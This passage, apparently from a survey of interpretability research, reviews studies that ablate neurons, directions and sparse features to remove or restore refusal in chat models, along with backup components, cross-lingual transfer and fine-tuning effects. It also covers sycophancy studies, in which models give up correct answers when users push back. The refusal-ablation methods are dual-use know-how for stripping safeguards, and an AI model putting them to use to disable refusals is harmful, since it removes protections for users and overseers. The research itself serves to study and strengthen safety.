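In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating 50 neurons flipped 5 of 12 prompts. Ablating 1,000 flipped all 12, but about half of the replies were garbled. Classifying replies only as refusal or compliance doesn't separate the garbled ones from real compliance.

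### Other models and other behaviours

The effect on the gap varies widely between models. In the paper's comparison, ablating 50 neurons lowered the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation had no effect, regardless of the number of neurons ablated.

The researchers relate these differences to a ratio that compares what the last layer adds to the gap with what the residual stream already carries into that layer. Across 13 models, this ratio explained 81% of the variation in the effect of ablation. The explanation is incomplete, since Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly higher ratio than Qwen3-4B but a smaller drop. Part of that difference comes from the ranking method. On the Llama model, 50 neurons chosen by a gradient method lowered the gap by 49.4%, while 50 chosen by $I_n$ lowered it by 33.7%.

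The zero for Gemma-2-9B could mean that refusal in this model does not depend on a small set of MLP neurons, or that the method failed to find them. Gemma rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the researchers acknowledge that their formula for $c_n$ needs a correction in such models. However, ablation lowered the gap for sycophancy in the same model by 58%, so the method can find influential neurons there.

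Of eight behaviours the researchers tested in Qwen3-4B, only refusal and sycophancy responded to ablation. Removing the neurons that ranked highest for language choice, factual recall, mathematics, reasoning, tool use and code had no effect. Adding a vector to the residual stream did switch replies from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts, but this method worked in only 3 of 19 models.

The sycophancy results show how much a finding can depend on the chosen outcome. The unmodified Qwen3.5-2B gave up correct answers on 36.7% of 30 questions when the user challenged it, and ablating 20 neurons reduced this to zero. But ablating 10 neurons also reduced how often the model corrected false claims in users' questions, from 51.5% of 200 prompts to zero. Doubling the activations of 10 neurons raised that rate to 88%. The researchers suggest that these neurons make the model second-guess whatever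 it has just read, including its own correct answers.

The first token can be a misleading sign of whether the model agrees with the user. When a user suggested that London was the capital of France, the ablated model began "Yes, that is correct", but then corrected the mistake, writing that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris the capital of France. The gap between "No" and "Yes" was −4.55 at one point in the reply and +4.02 three tokens later.

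### A sparse feature that writes the opening word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) reports that much of a refusal direction's effect is explained by the opening word of the response. It studies Qwen3-1.7B's refusals to answer factual questions, which usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". It does not test whether safety refusals use the same direction.

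The study broke the direction down into sparse features. Several were more active when the model was about to refuse, including one associated with apologies and another with formal language. Only one of them promoted the word "As". Adding that feature's vector to the residual stream, scaled to a little under half the activation's length, made a refusal opening the most likely next token on all 30 questions the model had previously answered wrongly. Adding the apology feature's vector produced no apologies.

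The full replies changed much less. The study compared four ways of producing the opening on the same 30 questions, two of which left the activations alone and simply supplied the opening word:

| Intervention | Replies judged to be refusals |
|---|---|
| Push along the refusal direction | 30% |
| Push along the opening-word feature | 30% |
| Supply the opening "As" | 37% |
| Supply the opening "No" | 27% |

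In the remaining replies, the model typically opened with a refusal and then answered. The similar rates suggest that pushing along the direction does little more than select the first word. But with 30 questions, an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 49%, so the routes' true rates could differ considerably. The feature also has a cosine of only 0.25 with the direction used in the test, and the rest of that direction promotes other refusal openings.

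On 30 questions that the model had refused without intervention, the same openings led to a refusal every time. An opening word can therefore predict refusal almost perfectly in an unmodified model but lose most of its predictive value after an intervention. The figure of 94% to 100% for the sign of the logit gap also describes unmodified models, so it may not hold after an intervention either.

The result may not hold as strongly elsewhere. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a vector shorter than the activation turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, while adding random vectors of the same length turned 3% to 20% into refusals. Adding a vector many times longer than the activation turned 87% into refusals.

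### Recognising harm and refusing

A safety circuit could also be a circuit that recognises harm and leads to refusal only through other components. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found information about harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. Activations cluster by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the formatting that follows. In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

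Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish the two. The researchers instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

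The bomb test is more informative than the cake test. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The cake test is ambiguous, because the model may have kept its judgement that cakes are harmless, or the direction may promote the word "No". In an online discussion, the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the share of "No" answers. Elsewhere in the study, it is the share of replies containing set refusal phrases. The researchers also accepted that the direction may elicit refusal words without a deeper decision to decline.

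The harmfulness direction needs the same scrutiny. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained where prompts fell along a harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. In those models, the direction may reflect how a request ends more than its content.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether harm features act on refusal features. They looked for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harm, and treated those shared by all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Forcing the harm features to strongly negative values reduced the refusal features' activations by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. A random feature set 100 times as large reduced them by 5% and 19%.

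In another test, the researchers held the refusal features at their normal values while changing the harm features. In Llama, this had little effect on refusal, as we would expect if harm features act mainly through refusal features. In Gemma, the harm features kept more of their effect on refusal. An ablation that reduces refusals may therefore have disrupted the recognition of harm, the refusal that normally follows, or both. Measuring the model's judgement of harm separately, as the cake and bomb tests do, helps show which of these happened. Some training methods rely on the distinction. *HARC* (2026), for example, fine-tunes models to link the harm and refusal directions more closely.

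### When broken text counts as success

An ablation can also eliminate refusals by making the model write nonsense, as in Marshall and colleagues' recurrent network. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) warns of this problem and rejects a reply if one token makes up more than 40% of the text, or if the number of distinct tokens is less than 30% of the total.

Such a screen catches repetition but not fluent text that ignores the request. Yeo and colleagues give examples of both from Llama after an intervention strong enough to make it unstable. One reply was a string of repeated words. Another answered a question about an illegal business with ordinary advice on starting a small company. Phrase matching and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted both replies as successfully bypassing refusal. The HarmBench classifier, which checks whether the reply does what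 the harmful request asked, counted neither as a success.

*Centered Ablation* (2026) compared these two classifiers on 120 incoherent replies that Gemma-2-9B produced after a difference-of-means direction was ablated. Llama Guard labelled 98.3% of the replies harmful, while the HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% harmful. The two agreed on fluent replies.

This disagreement created a false finding. Llama Guard classified 64.8% of replies as harmful under the usual ablation, compared with 18.4% under the paper's alternative method. With incoherent replies excluded, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%, and the difference was no longer significant.

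Phrase matching also becomes less reliable as interventions get stronger. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), its agreement with an independent judge fell to 60% at a high steering strength and to 50% at twice that strength. Broken text usually lacks refusal phrases and so is counted as non-refusal, but in Herring and colleagues' steering test, the keyword counter wrongly counted repetitive text as refusals.

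Sixty tokens may be enough to identify a stock refusal phrase, but not to tell whether a story or an article goes on to supply harmful content. Reasoning models need even longer replies because they write out a chain of thought before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cut the chain of thought after each sentence and let the model finish it ten times from each point, to find where the outcome was settled. It used prompts on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. For such prompts, a logit gap measured before the reasoning starts cannot determine whether the model will refuse.

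A harmfulness judge can then check whether the reply contains what the user asked for, if researchers first test the judge on broken and irrelevant text. The usual check on harmless prompts should also require answers in full sentences. In *Centered Ablation*, interventions that changed scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU by at most 0.7 points rewrote up to 88% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to harmless open-ended prompts. A multiple-choice score depends only on which of four letters has the highest logit, which can stay the same while most of the model's prose changes.

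## Backup components and competing circuits

Even with a sound measure of refusal, ablating one component at a time can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. A component may produce refusal in the unmodified model yet look unnecessary when ablated, because another component then produces the refusal instead.

### How a backup hides a component

Suppose the refusal logit gap on a harmful prompt is 8. Component A supplies most of it, and component B is inactive unless A is missing. Ablating A lowers the gap to 7, ablating B leaves it at 8, and ablating both lowers it to −2. A researcher who tests them separately will find effects of 1 and 0 and conclude that neither matters much, although ablating both lowers the gap by 10.

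Two components that are both active from the start can cause the same problem if either alone is enough to produce refusal, as under the maximum rule in the toy model. Redundancy of either kind might explain some of the refusals that remained in the anchoring study, where Llama still refused 48.7% of requests with its circuit scaled to zero.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that when they knocked out the name-writing heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar effect in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

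Researchers now usually call this effect self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to the model's normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream and can amplify what remains after an ablation. They traced another part to a few late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is ablated. They doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism.

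In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads take over in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name-writing heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

These heads may not be backups, however. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent self-repair comes from "counterweights", units that already oppose a signal in the unmodified model. Suppose a main component adds 10 to the refusal gap, a counterweight responds by subtracting 4, and everything else adds 2, for a total of 8. Ablating the main component removes the 10 but also the counterweight's −4, so the gap falls by only 6. The drop is smaller than 10 because the counterweight has stopped subtracting, which can look as if it repaired some of the damage.

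The study tested this in four chat models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the signal change, and 52 of those units were counterweights. If a unit switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed constant and then jumped.

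The distinction affects how to interpret tests of a safety circuit. If the other component is a counterweight, the fall of 6 accurately measures what the main component's signal adds overall. If it is a dormant backup, the fall is small even though the main component was producing nearly all of the effect. The study covers only the true-or-false task and the name task, so it doesn't show which of the two is more common in refusal.

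### Silent features in Gemma and Llama

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence of backups for refusal. Using 861 harmful prompts, they identified sets of sparse features in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT. Ablating the features in a set together changed refusals into compliance on 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features did so on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

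They then checked whether the critical features were active on the prompts. In Gemma, 1,656 of the 2,538 features had an activation of zero, as did 77 of the 110 in Llama. Ablating these features by setting them to zero should therefore have had no effect. But when the researchers left them out of the ablation, the number of prompts the model complied with fell from about 284 to 103 in Gemma and from about 603 to 372 in Llama.

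Prakash and colleagues conclude that the "only plausible explanation" is that ablating the active features lets silent ones switch on and compensate. The silent features must have become active at some point, because leaving them out would otherwise have made no difference, but they may not have been compensating for anything.

The silent features may instead have become active while the model was writing its reply. The check covered only activity on the prompt, so it would have missed features that were silent there but active on the words that followed. For the follow-up analysis, the researchers kept only those prompts on which ablating the silent features alone had some effect. Ablating a feature that is inactive at every position has no effect, so on those prompts some of the features were probably active somewhere all along.

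The ablation itself may also have created the activity. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on normal activations, and removing many features moves the residual stream away from those activations. The autoencoder may then show features as active even though the model doesn't use them as backups. The random control can't rule this out, because it used features that were active to begin with. A better control would ablate the active critical features together with other features that become active only after that ablation.

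The follow-up also found that 74% of the silent features in Llama became active on formatting tokens once the active ones were removed, and about 97% of these did so on the marker that opens the text. Each position in these models can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the opening marker are the same whatever the user asks, unless an intervention changes them. A feature that becomes active only there carries no information about whether the request is harmful. It could still support refusal, like component D in the earlier A × D example, but it can't replace a lost detector of harm.

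When the researchers forced the features to high values at the opening marker, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at still higher values it declined to discuss the topic. Llama only repeated "no". This controlled intervention shows that the features can influence refusal in Gemma, so a takeover remains plausible. To test for one directly, researchers could ablate the active features, record which silent ones turn on before the model writes anything, and then hold only those at zero.

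### Refusal directions at every layer

Refusal could also be redundant across layers. In a small replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment, posted on an online forum, a researcher computed a separate refusal direction at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Removing layer 12's direction at every layer stopped 97 of 100 refusals, as did removing each layer's own direction at that layer. Intervening on every layer except layer 12 stopped 98. The researcher concluded that layers carry refusal redundantly and that no single layer is necessary.

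The experiment shows that intervening at layer 12 is unnecessary when researchers intervene at every other layer. This doesn't mean the other layers could produce refusal without layer 12, because the residual stream passes from layer 12 straight into layer 13, where the intervention removes a direction that is probably very similar. Most of layer 12's contribution is therefore gone one layer later. To show that the other layers could produce refusal on their own, a researcher would have to remove layer 12's contribution and leave the other layers intact.

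### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more varied directions by training them. They looked for vectors that cause refusal of harmless requests when added and prevent refusal of harmful ones when ablated, while changing other behaviour little. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found not only single vectors but whole "concept cones". A cone contains every combination

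$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0 \text{ (not all zero)}$$

of $n$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled vectors worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). If the model used only (1, 1), intervening on either of the other two would still partly affect the component along (1, 1).

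Perpendicular vectors can also influence each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction perpendicular to the usual difference of means. When they ablated either one, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions $r$ and $v$ are "representationally independent" if, at every layer $\ell$ examined,

$$\cos(x^{(\ell)}, r) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{\text{without } v},\, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(\ell)}, v) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{\text{without } r},\, v)$$

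where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the normal activation and the subscript names the ablated direction. Ablating one direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged all the way through the model.

Several directions approximately met this standard and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each additional one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference of means. Combining difference-of-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect, which fits the suspicion that the 32 directions in the replication were mostly versions of one direction.

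Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The joint ablation supports this, but two directions can satisfy the criterion and still feed the same later component. The researchers also trained every direction towards the same target replies, generated with the difference of means. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* used planted pathways to show that a trained direction can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use.

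These directions are also not backups for one another. If they were, ablating one would have little effect because the others would take over, but the researchers selected each direction because ablating it alone reduces refusal. On the prompts where this happens, refusal seems to require all of the directions, which is closer to the toy model's minimum rule than to its maximum rule.

### Different methods, different rows

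In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) report redundancy among a model's weights. In four chat models, they used attribution to find rows that promote compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones. A row is the set of weights that produces one number in a layer's output. Setting the rows they found to zero made the models refuse more harmful requests.

To check that the choice of rows mattered, they also zeroed random rows in Llama-3.1-8B, with the same number in each layer. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model refused, with the random figures averaged over three draws:

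| Type of request | Selected rows zeroed | Random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The selected rows clearly matter more than random rows at the same depth. The medical and legal results are less convincing evidence about refusal, because the researchers had to zero 10% of the rows and the model could no longer solve any of the maths problems in a standard test.

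Two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, both increased refusal but chose largely different rows. Among the top 1% of rows, only 3% to 6% of those selected by either method were selected by both. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace" where many sets of rows are sufficient. They explicitly do not claim that any set is necessary or unique.

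Counting rows may exaggerate the difference. Each MLP neuron in these models multiplies two numbers, each produced by a separate row. Zeroing either row silences the neuron, so two methods could choose different rows and still silence the same neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 78% of the rows that relevance propagation ranked highest were of this kind. This can't explain the whole difference, because the two methods also favoured different depths in that model. The overlap in silenced neurons would be a better measure of redundancy than the overlap in rows.

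The experiment is also about control rather than mediation. The selected rows promote compliance, so removing them makes the model more likely to refuse. There are many ways to do this, but that doesn't mean the model has many circuits that produce refusal.

A stable ranking can still pick the wrong rows. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B using 8 text samples and again using 128. Ranking by average activation gave nearly the same order both times, with a correlation of 0.994. They then removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Perplexity reached about 140,000 with the activation ranking but only 98 with integrated gradients, whose ranking was less stable (0.965). In the refusal experiment, zeroing rows chosen by activation was meant to raise refusal of hateful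 requests but lowered it from 48.8% to 12.4%.

### When different circuits are the same mechanism

If two searches find different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the circuits may be two descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined this with a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture of all four. They ran three searches per condition in each of five small Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

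In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from the search rather than from the tokens. Two circuits from different bands shared only 37% of their combined edges on average, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band.

The circuits also worked on each other's inputs. The researchers added the edges found in only one band's circuits to the edges common to all conditions. The added edges improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. When the researchers copied activations from one band into runs on another in these larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time.

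Bayat Makou and colleagues call the misleading differences "phantom specialization". They attribute the differences to a model having several interchangeable routes, of which a search keeps only some, so small changes in the input can change which ones are kept. This differs from self-repair because the routes exist without any ablation. The researchers also trained small transformers that actually used separate components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

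The reply is persuasive for copying, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Refusal may be more varied, since a request about a weapon might not trigger it in the same way as one about a person's private data. Even so, given the study's results, researchers can't establish that two refusal circuits compete just by showing that they overlap little. They also have to show that the circuits behave differently, for example that each preserves refusal on prompts where the other fails.

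The study also shows how a loose test can hide what a circuit is missing. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. Doing this for the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### How unique a faithful circuit has to be

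A circuit can be faithful even if another circuit could also produce the refusal. If circuit A produces the refusal and circuit B takes over only when A is missing, A is a faithful account of the unmodified model, and an account that named B instead would be wrong. Interchangeable edges don't undermine the claim that a circuit is faithful either, as long as researchers don't present one selection of them as the only correct one.

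A high faithfulness score $F$ isn't enough to establish stronger claims about the circuit. The anchoring theorem, for example, fails if anything outside the circuit can change the outcome, including a component that normally does nothing. Similarly, a researcher who says that refusal happens only in these heads is claiming that there are no other routes to refusal, active or dormant.

Redundancy can lower a component's necessity score $N$, so a low $N$ is weak evidence against the component until researchers have looked for backups. But if they attribute a failed ablation to a backup, they have to find that backup and show that it works, because otherwise no result could ever count against a circuit.

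### Testing for backups

The simplest test is joint ablation. Researchers ablate the circuit alone, the suspected backup alone, and both together, then compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. In the opening example, the separate effects add up to 1 and the joint effect is 10. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

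The comparison should use the logit gap rather than the refusal rate. Suppose the gap is 8, and two components each contribute 5 without affecting each other. Removing either leaves a gap of 3, so the model still refuses, while removing both leaves −2, so it complies. The refusal rate would suggest that one component backs up the other, even though their effects on the gap just add up.

To find unsuspected backups, Gong and colleagues score each component by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the main circuit is removed. In the opening example, ablating B has an effect of 0 in the intact model and 9 without A, so B's score is 9. They prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2 small, their score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67%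 for the best method that used only the intact model.

They also checked that the signal was specific to the circuit. For other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the success rate fell to 40%, below chance. On other tasks and circuits, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12, so the method may work much less well outside the name task.

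Researchers can test whether a candidate does the repairing by removing the main circuit while freezing the candidate at the output it had in the intact model, so that it can't respond. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backup heads, the preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57. Freezing doesn't distinguish a dormant backup from a counterweight, since both respond to the main circuit's removal. Weakening the main circuit in steps can help tell them apart, because a counterweight should respond in proportion from the first step.

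Researchers can also repeat the whole search after removing the first circuit. Punzo and colleagues did this for their animacy circuits, removing the 20 most important connections in one test and the full circuit in another, and found no strong replacement in any of the four models. Researchers have to keep the first circuit ablated while they score other components. If they only excluded it from the list of candidates, it would keep running, and a backup that activates only when the first circuit is ablated would stay inactive.

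None of the refusal studies above ran any of these four tests in full. Prakash and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues both ran something close to joint ablation, but measured its effect on replies rather than on the logit gap. A repeated search for refusal circuits would need the usual check on harmless prompts after every round, because each round removes more of the model.

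## Whether a verified circuit carries over to other prompts, languages and models

A circuit can pass all the earlier tests in English and still play no part when the same model refuses in Hindi. The scores $F$ and $N$ are averages over a set of prompts, for one checkpoint (a version of the model's weights) and one measure of refusal. If 95% of the test prompts are in English and the rest in Hindi, an $N$ of 0.95 could mean that refusal depends entirely on the circuit in English and not at all in Hindi.

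*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats interventions on refusal as causal evidence within the model families that researchers tested, but "not for a universal representation". Even within a family, the evidence may not carry over, because further training can change how a single model refuses.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Chat models also decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals for safety or policy reasons formed one cluster, and refusals of incomplete or impossible requests formed another.

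The researchers then added each direction to the activations on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Each model had originally refused half of each group. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% in both groups, and the directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. The direction for humanising requests made the model stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests made it reply briefly that it didn't understand.

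The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses. But when a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rate shows little about how the directions differ. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rates, which ended at 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on benign ones.

Ablation separated the directions more clearly. Removing any one of them from Gemma stopped at most 14% of its refusals of harmful prompts, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 81%. The researchers attribute this to a component that all the kinds share. That is plausible, but the size of the jump is surprising because the mixed direction should behave somewhat like the individual ones. If the 11 directions had equal lengths and every pair had a cosine of 0.5, their average would have a cosine of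 0.74 with each of them.

The paper also reports that ablating a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but 30% to 50% of incomplete, impossible and humanising requests were still refused. This is hard to reconcile with another of its results, in which the main safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test set. The researchers say that they use these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant, "rather than to establish causal mediation". A circuit verified on harmful requests has been shown to explain only refusals of those requests until someone tests the other kinds separately.

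### Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts

A circuit can also carry over to prompts where refusal is the wrong response. *Risk and Refusal* computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide or self-harm. It then ablated that direction while Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B responded to social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. People who write such posts are usually expressing distress, not asking for dangerous instructions.

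Ablation lowered refusal of ordinary harmful requests from 95% to 12% in Phi and from 87% to 2% in Llama, while ablating a random direction barely changed it. The effect carried over to the posts in both models and all three datasets. In test sets built to include every post the model had refused, explicit refusals started at 19% to 31% and fell to 0.7% or less.

A judge model checked each reply for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The share of replies with at least one problem rose in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. On Reddit posts, it rose from 45% to 71% in Phi and from 48% to 72% in Llama. Counting only refusals would have made the transfer look successful, even though the replies did not become safer.

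Instructions written with clinicians reduced refusals and problems, and the researchers tested whether the instructions worked by shifting activations along the refusal direction. They measured this shift, then applied it without the instructions. On Reddit posts, this lowered Phi's refusals from 35.3% to 15.2%. Undoing the shift while keeping the instructions raised refusals from 1.7% to 10.5%, and random shifts of the same size had neither effect. In Llama, random shifts lowered refusals about as much as the measured shift did, and undoing the measured shift did not raise them.

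The direction therefore carries part of the instructions' effect on refusal in Phi, but there is no good evidence that it does in Llama. Even in Phi, it accounts for little of the improvement in the replies, since only 3.7% had a problem when the shift was undone, compared with 44.7% without the instructions.

### A shared harm signal in six languages

Many models refuse less reliably outside English. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using matched harmful and benign prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them.

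For each language, they computed the usual difference of means between harmful and benign prompts, which they call a harm direction rather than a refusal direction. In the middle of the network, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions for the Indian languages, and those directions had similarities of about 0.95 with one another. A second direction, computed from the difference between replies that refused and replies that complied, was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

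The harm direction still influenced refusal, but a test on one token would have missed it. When the researchers added it at layer 10 during a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. When they added it again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts in Indian languages that it had previously complied with. Adding a random vector of the same length made it refuse only about 13%. The harm direction also made the model refuse 4% of benign prompts.

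Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages arises after the model has detected harm. They suggest a possible mechanism involving the ten experts in each layer whose use correlates most strongly with harm for each language. The overlap between the English set and the sets for Indian languages fell from 0.43 in the middle of the network to 0.03 in the last layer, where chance would give about 0.04.

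This evidence is only correlational, and noise could also explain it. If the last layer's experts don't track harm in any language, the top ten will be mostly noise, and noisy sets overlap at about the chance level. Comparing the sets from two halves of the English prompts would help settle this.

Weaker detection of harm could also explain part of the gap, and a cosine would not show this because it ignores length. The English harm direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, and a probe for harm was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Strengthening the signal restored refusal, as we would expect if it had been too weak.

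The researchers also found that attention in the last layer works against refusal. Halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had complied with, but raised perplexity by 9%. Using gradient estimates, they found a similar arrangement in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with one late component promoting refusal and another opposing it. But amplifying Qwen's refusal-promoting components raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points before the text became incoherent. The general layout may carry over between the two models, but researchers have to measure the size of each effect separately in each model.

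### What further training does to a circuit

Some work on simpler tasks suggests that circuits persist through fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained small models to copy parts of a sequence, then fine-tuned them to refuse some of the sequences. Patching showed that refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for copying. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites similar evidence from chat models, where refusal directions transferred between base models and their post-trained versions.

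*SafeEvo* tracked a circuit while training the base version of Llama-3-8B to refuse. It began each search with the circuit from the previous checkpoint. Over 20 checkpoints, the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and overlap with the original circuit fell to about 0.60. However, the circuits found by independent searches of a single checkpoint overlapped by only 0.26. Overlap therefore depends heavily on where the search starts, so these figures are weak evidence that the circuit either persisted or changed.

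In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training, applying each to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate good replies, reasoning-augmented SFT adds written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and ORPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers then patched layers, MLPs and attention heads using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

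In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal, with a score of −0.33. After reasoning-augmented SFT, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal with a score of +0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, all the tested components promoted refusal by similar amounts after SFT and ORPO, with scores between +0.24 and +0.47. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the attention heads had almost no effect, and one late MLP worked against refusal, with a score of −0.44.

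Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, not just the data, determines how a model refuses. The contrast with reasoning-augmented SFT is fairly convincing because it recurs in the refusal directions of all three models. Some finer differences are less certain because ORPO used a different set of prompts. The researchers also used only one random seed, so they can't tell how much a second run of the same method would differ. When they resampled the prompts for Gemma, the ranking of components was unstable after SFT and ORPO, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.39, compared with 0.93 after reasoning-augmented SFT.

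The clearest test comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, because they repeated the ablation after training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs they also trained the models on 500 safety examples, either by teaching them the reference replies or by keeping their logits close to the original model's. At each checkpoint, they recomputed the refusal direction and ablated it on 60 new harmful prompts. These are the results for Llama:

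| Training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 97% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.89 | 64% | 65% |
| Tasks and reference replies | 0.83 | 100% | 6% |
| Tasks and original logits | 0.995 | 98% | 71% |
| Tasks, replies and logits | 0.99 | 95% | 54% |

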